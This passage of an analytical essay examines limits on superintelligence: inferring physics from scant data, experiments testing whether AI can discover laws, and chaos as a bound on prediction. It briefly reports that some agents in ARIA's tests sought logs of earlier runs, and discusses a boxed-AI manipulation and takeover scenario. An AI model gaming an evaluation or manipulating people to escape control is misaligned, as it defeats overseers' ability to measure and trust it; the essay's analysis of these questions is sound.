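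Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. At the Earth's surface their predictions differ by roughly one part in a billion. Astronomers needed telescopes and a very long series of observations to find the first evidence for the difference, which was in Mercury's orbit. The long axis of that orbit turns slowly, and Newton's theory left 43 arcseconds of the turning per century unexplained, about a hundredth of a degree.

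The blade of grass doesn't help much. How far it bends depends on gravity but also on its weight and stiffness, which the camera doesn't show. titotal also reveals that the post's two pictures, of an apple and of grass, are computer graphics made without any law of gravity. A system that deduced general relativity from them would be wrong about the world they show. One commenter replied that the models of the apple and the grass must have come from somewhere, so even fake pictures contain clues about the real world. That's true, but the same clues are consistent with many different possible worlds in which artists could have made these pictures.

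### Whether relativity is the simpler law

The best defense of Yudkowsky came from a commenter who didn't defend the three frames at all and said that part might be an overstatement. The commenter's point was that Newton's law isn't automatically the default. Both theories predict almost the same force between everyday objects, so measuring that force favors neither. Without evidence to separate them, the simpler theory should rank higher, and the simpler one might be Einstein's. It fits on one line:

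Rμν − ½Rgμν + Λgμν = κTμν

The left side of Einstein's equation describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the matter and energy in them. titotal doubted that this was simpler than Newton's law, which takes fewer symbols and much less code to simulate. The commenter answered that the amount of simulation code reflects how hard a law is to calculate with, while Solomonoff induction depends only on how long the law takes to state. Physicists admire some laws with short equations that nobody knows how to solve in general. The commenter also suspected titotal of counting the description of curved space toward the complexity of Einstein's law without counting the description of flat space toward Newton's.

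This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that relativity is simpler. The single line is short because each symbol abbreviates a long definition. A program would have to include all of those definitions, and neither side counted the bits. As with Legg and Hutter's scores, the answer could also depend on the programming language, and one with curved geometry built in would favor relativity. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that Solomonoff induction predicts well in the long run even with a terrible choice of language. But if two laws predict the same frames, more frames won't reduce the language's bias toward one of them.

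One of titotal's rival theories supports Yudkowsky's argument. Webcam footage of an apple falling in a room on Earth would look the same as footage of an apple floating in a spaceship while the floor accelerates up to meet it. Einstein built general relativity on the idea that no experiment in a small closed room could distinguish the two cases. A system that noticed both explanations fit equally well, and asked why, would be following Einstein's line of reasoning.

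Another commenter gave a different reason why simpler laws of gravity fail. Apples and grass depend on chemistry, which depends on quantum mechanics, so they couldn't exist in a purely Newtonian world. A hypothesis that explains the whole picture, including the shine on the apple, might therefore have to contain much of real physics. But it would also have to explain how those laws lead, through a planet, an apple tree and a camera, to these particular pixels. A third commenter argued that these connecting facts take far more bits to specify than the laws do.

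Hutter shows why the bits needed to locate an observer have to be counted. Writing the whole numbers in binary, one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on), produces a string that contains every possible video, and a very short program can print it. But the program predicts nothing until someone specifies where our video is in the string, which takes about as many bits as the video itself. Hutter finds that locating an observer in the universe of ordinary physics takes far fewer bits, about 75 for the star, 3 for the planet and 33 for the person. This doesn't include the bits needed to specify the accidents of history that gave the apple its spots.

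Whether Yudkowsky's claim is true also depends on what "under consideration" means. He wrote that the system would have general relativity under consideration, not that it would deduce it, and a superintelligence could consider far more hypotheses than the three or four that a person might. Solomonoff induction starts with every computable hypothesis, so it has general relativity under consideration before the first frame. On that reading the claim is true, but it would be true without the apple. If "under consideration" means probable enough to act on, the frames would have to favor relativity over its simpler rivals, and titotal is right that they don't. If a constant downward pull takes 100 fewer bits to state and fits the frames equally well, it stays 2^100 times as likely as relativity.

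### Thinking it through

Solomonoff induction also places no limit on computation. No program can carry it out exactly, and approximating it by brute force would take far too long. There are about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ programs of 500 bits, and Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would need about 10⁹² years to perform even one operation for each.

People found general relativity without trying every program, so there are much better ways to search than that. OneManyNone argues that these better methods depend on earlier knowledge. Each inference builds on earlier ones, and a system can skip steps only if it already has ideas it can reuse. On this view, a superintelligence that knows nothing about the world is a contradiction. A system designed to be good at discovering gravity would have knowledge built into it, and that knowledge would have to come from somewhere.

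OneManyNone's argument seems plausible, but it isn't a proof. OneManyNone doesn't know how many steps it takes to discover gravity and only assumes the number is large. Yudkowsky partly agrees. He would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will ever come close to using its observations with ideal efficiency. But his claim requires only that it use them far better than we do, and the people in his story had ten years to think about each frame.

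Yudkowsky offers Einstein as a real example in the companion essay *Einstein's Speed*. He writes that Einstein had almost no experimental data pointing to general relativity. Einstein instead studied the known laws of physics, worked out what they had in common, and looked for a law of gravity of the same kind. The essay also says Einstein made no mistakes along the way that he needed more evidence to correct. A commenter pointed out that Einstein in fact followed a false trail from 1913 to 1915, and gave it up partly because his equations predicted a motion for Mercury that was too small by a factor of two, which was one of his main reasons. Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

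Einstein's success still shows that someone with good expectations about what a law should look like can find one with very little new data. But he got those expectations from earlier data, including two centuries of success for Newton's law, the equations of electricity and magnetism, and the fact that heavy and light things fall at the same rate. Three frames of an apple would give an AI system almost none of this. Experiments can test whether an AI system could repeat his step if it were given the physics of his day.

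### Starting with the library

Real AI systems start with far more than three frames. They train on an enormous amount of human writing, including textbooks on relativity, so they know of the theory before they see any apple. titotal says that no real artificial general intelligence would be anywhere near as constrained as the one in the thought experiment, and also accepts that an AI could have worked out the laws of physics much faster than people did from the same experiments. A system might find a good deal that people have missed in the data they already have.

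The limit matters when the existing data fit several answers and somebody has to make a new observation. Intelligence still helps, because a more intelligent experimenter can choose better experiments. By the rule about bits, a good experiment is one whose possible results divide the remaining probability about evenly. With a thousand equally likely theories, ten such experiments would be enough to find the right one. If each experiment eliminated only 1% of the remaining theories, it would take almost 700. But even the better experimenter has to carry out ten experiments, and some may require equipment as specialized as Cavendish's.

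## Experiments on whether AI can find unknown laws of nature

In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Demis Hassabis proposed an "Einstein Test". Developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it arrived at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis would consider passing the test a sign of true artificial general intelligence.

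A library from 1911 contains far more of what a system would need to find general relativity than three frames of a falling apple do. Einstein had published special relativity, which covers observers moving at constant speed, in 1905. He had also argued that someone in a closed elevator can't tell gravity from acceleration. Mathematicians had already developed the geometry of curved spaces that general relativity uses. A system could check its theory against the part of Mercury's motion that Newton's theory left unexplained, which astronomers had already measured. It would still have to combine these ideas into one law of gravity, and Einstein took four more years to do that.

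### Models trained on old books

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried a harder version. He trained a language model only on text from before 1900, so its training data didn't cover special relativity either, and tried to get it to come up with quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. The model has about 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and Hla trained it on about 22 billion tokens.

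*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an Einstein-style scientific breakthrough?"; Zhang, 2026), an article that draws on a report in *Nature*, describes how Hla told the model about experiments that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's explanation that light arrives in packets of energy. But it didn't develop the idea, and most of its answers only imitated the language of old physics books. Even when Hla gave it the elevator thought experiment, it didn't arrive at general relativity. The answer about pulses is also weaker evidence of discovery than it seems, because Newton thought light consisted of particles, and many books from before 1900 discussed his theory.

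Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained a larger model, talkie, with 13 billion parameters, on English text up to 1930. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) puts its training data at 260 billion tokens from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. That text covers general relativity, so talkie can't be used for Hassabis's test, but its developers could look at how well it anticipates later knowledge. According to Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein’s Relativity?*, they also gave it programming problems, although electronic computers didn't exist in 1930, and compared it with a twin model trained on modern text.

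They found that talkie could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Some historical documents are misdated, and digitizing can mix up material from different periods. A scan of a 1920 book, for example, may be of a 1955 reprint with a new introduction. Such leaks are hard to find and could ruin an Einstein test. A 700-token encyclopedia entry would be less than a three-hundred-millionth of talkie's training data, but if it explained general relativity, nobody could tell whether the model had discovered the theory or read about it.

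talkie's developers took precautions. They converted page images to text with older software, because modern AI models that read images sometimes insert present-day facts into old documents. *Time Machine Experiments* also warns against the obvious shortcut of telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1911. The instruction doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, which can affect an answer even when the question doesn't mention it.

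One check for leaks is to compare how well a model predicts text from before and after its cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures this in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. The figure is higher for later text by 41% for talkie, 40% for Hla's model, and 30% for the paper's own model, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff. These gaps suggest that the models were trained on little later text, but an average can't rule out a few leaked pages.

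All these models are small, so their failures are weak evidence about frontier systems. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. By that estimate, Hla's model received about a seven-hundredth of the computation that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and talkie about a fifteenth. In *Chronologic* (2026), talkie scored 22.6 on questions about the past and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2, which suggests that the modern model contains much more knowledge of talkie's own period than talkie does.

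A much larger historical model may be hard to build because old text is limited. Modern models could write more in the same style, but they might add modern knowledge. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues avoid the need for old text by rewriting landmark discoveries as puzzles without technical terms and giving them to existing models. A model that has read about the discovery might still recognize it.

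### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Another way to keep out later knowledge is to train a model on no text. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million parameters only on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Each system had up to ten planets, and the full dataset contained 20 billion tokens. The network learned to predict the next position in a sequence, as a language model learns to predict the next word. Its average squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes the planets stay where they are.

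Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, because he had found that planets move in ellipses. Newton later found a force that explains the ellipses and also applies to falling apples and tides. Vafa and colleagues tested whether their network had learned Newton's law of gravity or could only predict orbits, as Kepler could. They gave it some examples of the correct force on a planet and trained it to predict the rest, reasoning that a network that had learned the law should need only a few. For our solar system they supplied 1% of the forces, and the network predicted the others poorly.

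They then trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and ran a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. If the network had learned Newton's law, the program should have found

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the star and the planet and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues ran the search on five samples, each drawn from many solar systems, and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. Its value always lies between 0.54 and 1, whereas the true force changes by a factor of almost 20,000 between the smallest and largest orbits in the simulation. I read these formulas as a sign that the network had no law of gravity, more than as five rival laws. The search itself worked, since it found Newton's law all five times when it used predictions from a simple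 method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

A heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also harder to move, so its mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star. Nobody could work out m₂ from such orbits. This limitation doesn't apply to another network that Vafa and colleagues trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. Its formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was also wrong.

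They also tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions from an orbit and the force at ten of them, but the instructions didn't say that these ten values were forces. Most predictions of the force at the other positions were poor, even though these models must have read Newton's law many times.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the network's failure partly to how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate symbol. The network therefore had to learn from examples that interval 3,000 lies next to interval 3,001, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added small random errors to the training data so that it would learn to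 recover from its own mistakes.

With these changes the network still learned Kepler's method. When it could see the last hundred positions, Liu and colleagues could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly from its internal activity, and the force less well. When they let it see only the last two positions, the result was the other way around. The reason is that over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give

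next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + a(Δt)²

where a is the acceleration that gravity causes. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. To get the bend right from only two positions, the network has to work out the acceleration, and therefore the force.

The failure in the original study therefore isn't a general limit on neural networks. But Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs no more. They also had to know which force to look for in order to find it inside the network, which never wrote down a law. Every planet in their data orbited a star of the same mass. Perhaps the most important finding is that the network given a longer record predicted orbits more accurately. Training a system only to predict can therefore favor learning the ellipse over learning the force, although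 someone would need the force to work out the path of a new spacecraft.

Programs designed to search for formulas do better. *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws* (2026) describes one that analyzed data on the Solar System and other planetary systems. It found two relationships between a planet's mass m, its orbital radius R and the time T it takes to go around a star of mass M:

F = 4π²mR / T² and T² = 4π²R³ / GM

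Substituting the second into the first gives F = GMm/R², Newton's law of gravitation. But people had already done part of Newton's work by choosing which quantities to give the program, namely masses, radii and periods.

### Five worlds with invented laws

The orbit network could only learn from the data it received. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, tested AI agents that choose their own experiments. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (June 2026) describes five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world has around five hidden rules and behaves quite differently from Earth, so a model can't simply recall the answers. ARIA keeps the rules secret to keep them out of future models' training data.

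The agent, called Albert, is a language model that takes on several roles. As an explorer, it makes some initial measurements with the three to six instruments in each world. A theorist then proposes hypotheses and experiments to test them, a director picks an experiment, and a technician runs it. The loop repeats until the director judges the theory complete or 24 hours have passed.

ARIA ran each model three times in each world and counted the rules in its best attempt. The two newest models had very different strengths:

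| Simulated world | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relationships | All but one rule | All rules |
| Chemistry | All 5 rules | 2 rules |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | At most 3 of 5 rules in each | At most 3 of 5 rules in each |

If every world had exactly five rules, GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of the 25 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at most 16. In ecology, genetics and physics, there were some rules that no model found. ARIA compared models going back to Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that scores rose significantly over the most recent six months, so the June results probably understate what current models can do.

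ARIA's scoring was generous in that it didn't deduct anything for wrong rules. A system that proposed five true rules and twenty false ones would have discovered much less than its score suggests. But ARIA gave no credit for partly correct rules. GPT and Gemini models did the scoring. They agreed on every score, and people checked many of the results, which lessens any concern about a conflict of interest.

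In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts. These logs were useful evidence about the rules, but using them would defeat the purpose of the test, so ARIA then isolated the runs from each other.

### Why choosing experiments matters

Suppose a room has one lamp and two switches, and the owner always flips both switches together. An observer can never learn which switch controls the lamp just by watching, but can find out by flipping one switch alone, because the two possible explanations then predict different results.

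Cavendish did this when he moved his lead balls to the other side of the small ones, and ARIA's agents could do it whenever two rules explained their measurements equally well. In the orbit study, the network could also have solved the problem of the missing mass if it had been able to put a moon around one of the planets, because the moon's orbit would have revealed that planet's mass.

But an agent also has to choose well. In a second ARIA test, the agent mixed 40 base compounds to make the best possible material, and every experiment lowered its score. Some versions of the agent could write their own programs, and some could keep notes on good strategies from earlier runs. ARIA found surprisingly little automatic benefit from either. The programs helped in some runs, but in others the agent got stuck in a long debugging loop.

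ARIA's worlds are easier to study than the real one. Their instruments are simulated, so an experiment needs no laboratory time or materials. The instruments can detect everything in these worlds. The agents also knew that there were rules to find, whereas Einstein had to recognize for himself that gravity needed a new theory.

### Whether language models can make Einstein's leap

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that no language model could have done what Einstein did. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, starts from a letter in which Einstein described science as a jump from experience to axioms, followed by deduction of their consequences. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of inference. If you know that rain wets the street and you see rain, you can deduce that the street will be wet. If you see wet streets after rain many times, you can infer the rule by induction. Abduction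 invents an explanation for something surprising, such as guessing that a pipe has burst when the street is wet under a clear sky.

According to Zahavy, induction can't explain how general relativity was discovered because there was so little data to generalize from. Experiments had confirmed to one part in a billion that objects of different mass fall at the same rate, as Newton's theory assumed. Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly, and astronomers blamed it on an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. Deduction can't explain the discovery either, because it needs axioms to start from, so Zahavy attributes the discovery to abduction.

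According to The Decoder, Zahavy grants that language models can identify known causes, such as the disease behind a patient's symptoms, but argues that they can't invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words. Einstein did this by imagining physical situations, so Zahavy thinks AI will need models that simulate the physical world. Zahavy concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions.

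The point about scarce data is less convincing than it seems. Einstein had few observations that contradicted Newton, but he had two successful theories that contradicted each other. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. A system could deduce that conflict from a library of 1911. It could then look for the simplest law of gravity that fits special relativity and everything Newton got right. Solomonoff induction would do that, and it is still induction even though it relies on simplicity as well as on how often something happens.

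ARIA's results also count against a broad version of Zahavy's claim. An agent that found all five rules of an unfamiliar chemistry must have proposed rules that don't hold on Earth and then tested them. It might have assembled those rules from familiar ideas, though, and outsiders can't judge how big a leap they required because the rules are secret. The rules that no model found may have required a bigger leap, or just more careful experiments.

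AI's mathematical results from 2026 are harder to classify. In May, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Zhang reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, the orbit study's senior author, called this a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced small new abstractions and didn't rely on brute force. Mullainathan added that it still combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October contradicted an assumption that many researchers had built on, so a system that only repeated expert opinion couldn't have found it.

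Somebody has to think of the construction that makes a proof work, and the axioms don't determine which one to try. Zahavy can answer that a proof is deduction because it starts from accepted axioms, but that is true only of the finished proof. The proofs are good evidence that AI can invent useful ideas within a known framework, but weaker evidence that it could replace the framework. An AI system doing mathematics can also check its idea with a proof checker, while a physicist with a new theory of gravity has to compare it with observations.

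Knowledge of existing physics doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that researchers at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers marked wrong on six physics tests and found that only 12 contained real physics errors by the model. Some leading models had scored as low as 30%, and scores rose to as much as 94% after the researchers fixed the flawed questions. Language models have also contributed to new physics. In a February 2026 particle physics result discussed by Anthropic (2026), people chose the problem and a model found a simpler and more general formula.

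In all these cases, people chose what to work on. Hla chose the photoelectric effect for his model, and ARIA chose the worlds for its agents. Zhang points to the physicist Max Planck, who had a formula that matched measurements of the light from hot objects but kept asking why it worked, which led him to the idea that energy comes in packets. These experiments didn't test whether AI would notice such a puzzle by itself and persist with it.

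Zahavy's claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of the leap goes well beyond the evidence, because the historical models are too small to settle the question and the orbit network wasn't a language model. There is also no direct evidence that a frontier system would pass Hassabis's test. For most goals the answer may not matter much, since a better malaria vaccine or a cheaper battery doesn't require new fundamental laws of physics.

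## Predicting chaotic systems and future events

Even a system that knew every law of nature would need to know the present state of the world to predict the future. Laplace imagined an intellect that knew both exactly. Heninger and Johnson grant that exact knowledge might allow exact predictions, but nobody has it, so they ask what can be predicted from approximate knowledge.

An approximate measurement often gives an approximate prediction. If you misjudge a train's speed by 1%, you'll be wrong about its travel time by about 1%. But in a chaotic system, a small error grows exponentially until the prediction is no better than a guess. Some error is unavoidable because instruments record a finite number of digits, computers round their results, and heat and quantum effects keep atoms moving in ways nobody can measure completely. Better equipment removes only part of this error. Heninger and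 Johnson conclude that chaos provably limits some predictions, however intelligent the system that makes them.

### The forecast horizon

Suppose a forecast starts with an error δ₀ and errors double every d days. After t days the error is

δ(t) = δ₀ · 2^(t/d)

Let Δ be the error at which the forecast becomes useless, because quoting the average weather for the time of year would do as well. Setting δ(T) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the forecast horizon:

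T = d · log₂(Δ/δ₀)

The starting error appears only inside the logarithm, so data k times better add d · log₂ k days, however good the data were before. If errors double every two days, the gains are these:

| Improvement in the starting data | Days added to the forecast |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.6 |
| 1,000 times | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 times | 39.9 |
| 10⁵⁵ times | 365 |

Even this is too optimistic for real weather, because the formula assumes that errors of every size double at the same rate. That is roughly true of the three-equation model that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963. Palmer recounts that people usually trace the "butterfly effect" to this model. But in 1969 Lorenz showed that prediction is harder in an atmosphere with eddies of many sizes, because errors in the small eddies grow much faster.

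*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes how a tiny error grows in a weather forecast. It grows fastest in storm clouds, and within 6 to 12 hours the forecast has the clouds in the wrong places. The error then spreads outward through waves in the air and, after about two weeks, reaches the largest weather patterns on the planet.

Better data can't push this limit back indefinitely, because smaller errors grow faster. In a simplified example, an error takes a week to grow from the size of a storm to the size of a continent. Growing to the size of a storm from the next size down takes half a week, and each smaller step takes half as long as the one above it. The total is 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … days, which never exceeds 14, so even an error the size of a butterfly would spoil the forecast within two weeks.

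Selz and Craig report an estimate that this effect takes over once the starting error falls to about a tenth of today's. Until then, better data can still extend forecasts. *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?*, which used some of the most detailed global simulations then available, put the practical limit at around ten days and found that a tenfold improvement in the starting data would extend it by up to five days. A further tenfold improvement should add much less.

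### Twelve bounces

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates a limit on prediction for a much simpler system. Three disks of radius R = 2 centimeters are arranged in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table, with gaps of L = 5 centimeters between them. The player wants to keep a ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose the ball arrives slightly to one side of where the player expected, by a distance x. Because the disk is round, the ball meets a surface tilted by at least x/R more than expected, and the bounce doubles that angle. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, it is off by at least 2Lx/R, which with these numbers is 5x. After N bounces an initial error x₀ has become at least

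(2L/R)^N · x₀ = 5^N · x₀

An initial error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ meters, grows by a factor of 244 million over twelve bounces, to 2.4 centimeters. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the center of the next disk may miss it. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the game beyond twelve bounces.

The limit of 12 bounces is too low, at least as a limit from quantum mechanics. Heninger argues that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom, since a more exact position makes the speed less certain. That would be right for an electron, but for an 80-gram steel ball the principle allows a precision about ten million times finer. Correcting the mistake raises the limit only to about 22 bounces, so it hardly affects the argument. Someone who could place the ball to within a hundredth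 of a millimeter would lose track of it within five bounces.

### How far AI has moved the limit for weather

AI has changed weather forecasting more than almost any other predictive science. Conventional programs use the laws of physics to calculate how the air moves. An AI weather model instead learns from about 40 years of records how the atmosphere changes over a short period, such as six hours. It makes longer forecasts by using each prediction as the input for the next.

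The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing AI forecasts alongside its physics-based ones in 2025. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the AI system's errors are 5 to 15% lower for most variables over the first 15 days. For rain, this means forecasting up to one day further ahead with the same accuracy. The horizon formula gives a similar result. If errors double every two days, cutting them by 15% extends the forecast by about half a day. The AI system also predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones better, though it tends to underestimate their strength.

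ECMWF runs its AI and physics-based systems many times from slightly different starting points to show the range of possible weather. A second comparison, *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026), found that the physics-based set of forecasts was substantially better than the AI set at every lead time it examined. Statistical corrections for each system's systematic errors removed most of the difference. The AI system produces its forecasts ten times faster and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

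Neither result extends the forecast horizon very far. ECMWF still describes forecasts for the third and fourth weeks as very challenging, even though they cover only average conditions. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, argue that AI models do badly beyond two weeks because they are trained to predict fine details that nobody can predict at that range. They built a model that forecasts only the slowly changing parts of the weather. It is about as good as ECMWF's physics-based system, and better on several measures in weeks five and six.

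The success of AI weather models is a reason to be cautious about confident claims of limits. One older estimate held that forecasting from past weather alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. It assumed a method that looks for a past day resembling today, whereas neural networks learn general patterns. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found another reason the networks succeed. The training records leave out small, fast motions, so the networks learn how those motions affect the large patterns on average without learning how quickly errors in the small motions grow.

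The AI weather model Pangu-Weather shows the effect. The version that runs in 24-hour steps gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the version that uses one-hour steps, which was trained on more detailed records, its forecasts were useful for only two days.

But the same omission makes AI models poor evidence about where the final limit of predictability lies. Selz and Craig gave six of them starting states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some behaved as if the weather had no such limit. In others the differences grew quickly, but only because of numerical noise, which in some cases disappeared on a different type of processor.

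### Thirty-day forecasts made afterwards

One experiment seems to break the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, ran GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, from the recorded state of the atmosphere at 732 times in 2020. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed, calculated how to change the starting state to make the forecast fit better, and repeated this hundreds of times.

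The changes were no bigger than typical errors in weather records, but they cut the average squared error at ten days by 86%. Even the worst of the 732 cases improved by 77%. In 61 of the forecasts, calculated with more digits, useful skill lasted 27.5 days and detectable skill lasted 33.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method searches for a starting state whose simulated weather matches the weather that later occurred. Finding one doesn't help anyone forecast a future month. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and claim only that some starting states allow a skillful month-long forecast.

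Even that depends on whether the changes brought the starting state closer to the truth or made up for flaws in GraphCast. A more accurate starting state should help other models too. The changes helped Pangu-Weather most on the fourth day, when they reduced its error by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day.

In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and instead adjusted GraphCast itself to fit the known weather. This cut the error over ten days by 76%, almost the same as the 79% from adjusting the starting state. A good fit therefore can't show whether the error came from the starting state or the model. When they kept only the changes to the starting state that also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast, GraphCast's error fell by only 31%. They now ask where meaningful fitting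 ends and overfitting begins, and are less sure that their 30-day result shows a longer limit on predicting the atmosphere.

The two-week limit is also open to some doubt, because it comes largely from simulations. Vonich and Hakim suggested that small errors may affect the large patterns only weakly. If so, leaving out the effects of those errors doesn't make AI models less accurate. That may be true, but establishing it would require forecasts made in advance.

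### Getting results without a forecast

Limits on prediction make a goal harder to achieve only if the goal requires the prediction. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on June 10 next year, but an insurer who sells rain cover for outdoor weddings needs to know only the share of June days that are wet. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might find patterns in them that people have missed. But in some systems the statistics themselves drift unpredictably, and in others they depend on how the system started.

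One can also choose a plan that works whatever happens. A ship's captain who can't predict the wind three weeks ahead carries enough fuel for headwinds. Professional pinball players do something similar. According to Heninger, they catch the ball on a flipper, stop it, and aim for a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to them, so it spends little time among the disks. Heninger takes this as evidence of a limit, because players have to avoid the part of the table they can't predict.

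A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, the version of the essay on the forum LessWrong, called this a non sequitur. The calculation is about an idealized table with no player, and it doesn't show how high a score even a human could reach. Another commenter, under Heninger and Johnson's post, objected that intelligence is about "doing things" and that predicting is only part of it. Both objections are right about pinball. A professional's score depends on controlling the ball, and the twelve-bounce limit doesn't show how long a good player can do that.

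Control can work even among the disks. Suppose a camera locates the ball to within a tenth of a millimeter after each bounce, and a magnet under the table nudges it back on course. The error grows to about half a millimeter by the next disk, where the camera measures again. With a strong enough magnet, the ball could stay on course for thousands of bounces, although nobody could have predicted more than a few of them without the corrections. Success now depends on how much an error grows between corrections.

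Chaos can reduce the effort needed to steer a system, because a small push has a large effect later. In the 1980s NASA used several close passes by the Moon to send an old satellite to a comet with very little fuel.

To steer a chaotic system, a controller has to measure it before errors get large, know what a push will do, and be able to push hard enough in the right places. That is easy with one steel ball, but steering a hurricane would require instruments and machinery over a large stretch of ocean, which better reasoning wouldn't supply.

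*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos would limit what a superintelligent system could do, but denies that this would stop it from outsmarting humanity and taking over. That seems correct as a reply to the strongest reading of Heninger and Johnson. People who opposed the system would face the same forecast horizon, and a plan that can be corrected along the way doesn't need a long one. Chaos does rule out a plan that sets off a long chain of delicate events and makes no corrections afterward.

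### Chaos in the brain

Some stories about superintelligence involve that sort of plan. AI Impacts, which also published Heninger and Johnson's investigation, describes one in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). An AI confined to a box says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This starts a series of events too complicated for any human to follow, and the AI achieves its goal.

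Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the human brain would make such control harder. Their evidence is strongest for small parts of the brain. Single neurons, small networks of neurons, and neurons in living sense organs can all behave chaotically, though each can also behave regularly. It is an open question whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic, and whether it amplifies atomic-scale disturbances enough to affect decisions. They think chaos likely makes some important aspects of behavior unpredictable, but they don't claim to have proved it.

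AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) calls the strong claim, that all human behavior is chaotic, clearly false, since we can predict some things about people long in advance. A person who has taken the 8:15 train every weekday for ten years will probably be on it next Tuesday. The weaker claim, that some behavior is chaotic, is compatible with much successful manipulation. A swindler can say something, watch the reaction and adjust, without predicting the victim's every thought. Someone who sends the same false invoice to ten thousand companies needs to know only roughly how many will pay.

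The boxed AI story would be implausible even if brains weren't chaotic. The plan relies on several people, whose meetings depend on traffic, illness and the weather, and the AI can't adjust it once the listener has left the room. Persuasion experiments are better evidence about manipulation than the dynamics of neurons, because they measure how many people change their minds.

### Forecasting human affairs

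Elections and wars have no known doubling time for errors, so nobody can calculate how far ahead they can be predicted, as Heninger did for pinball. But people can compare forecasters. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They expected people to be close to the limit of possible accuracy already, because so much of what decides these events is unpredictable.

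Metaculus, a website where people and programs estimate the probabilities of future events, has since run a series of contests between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best AI forecasting programs, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question, where zero would mean a tie:

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
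|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

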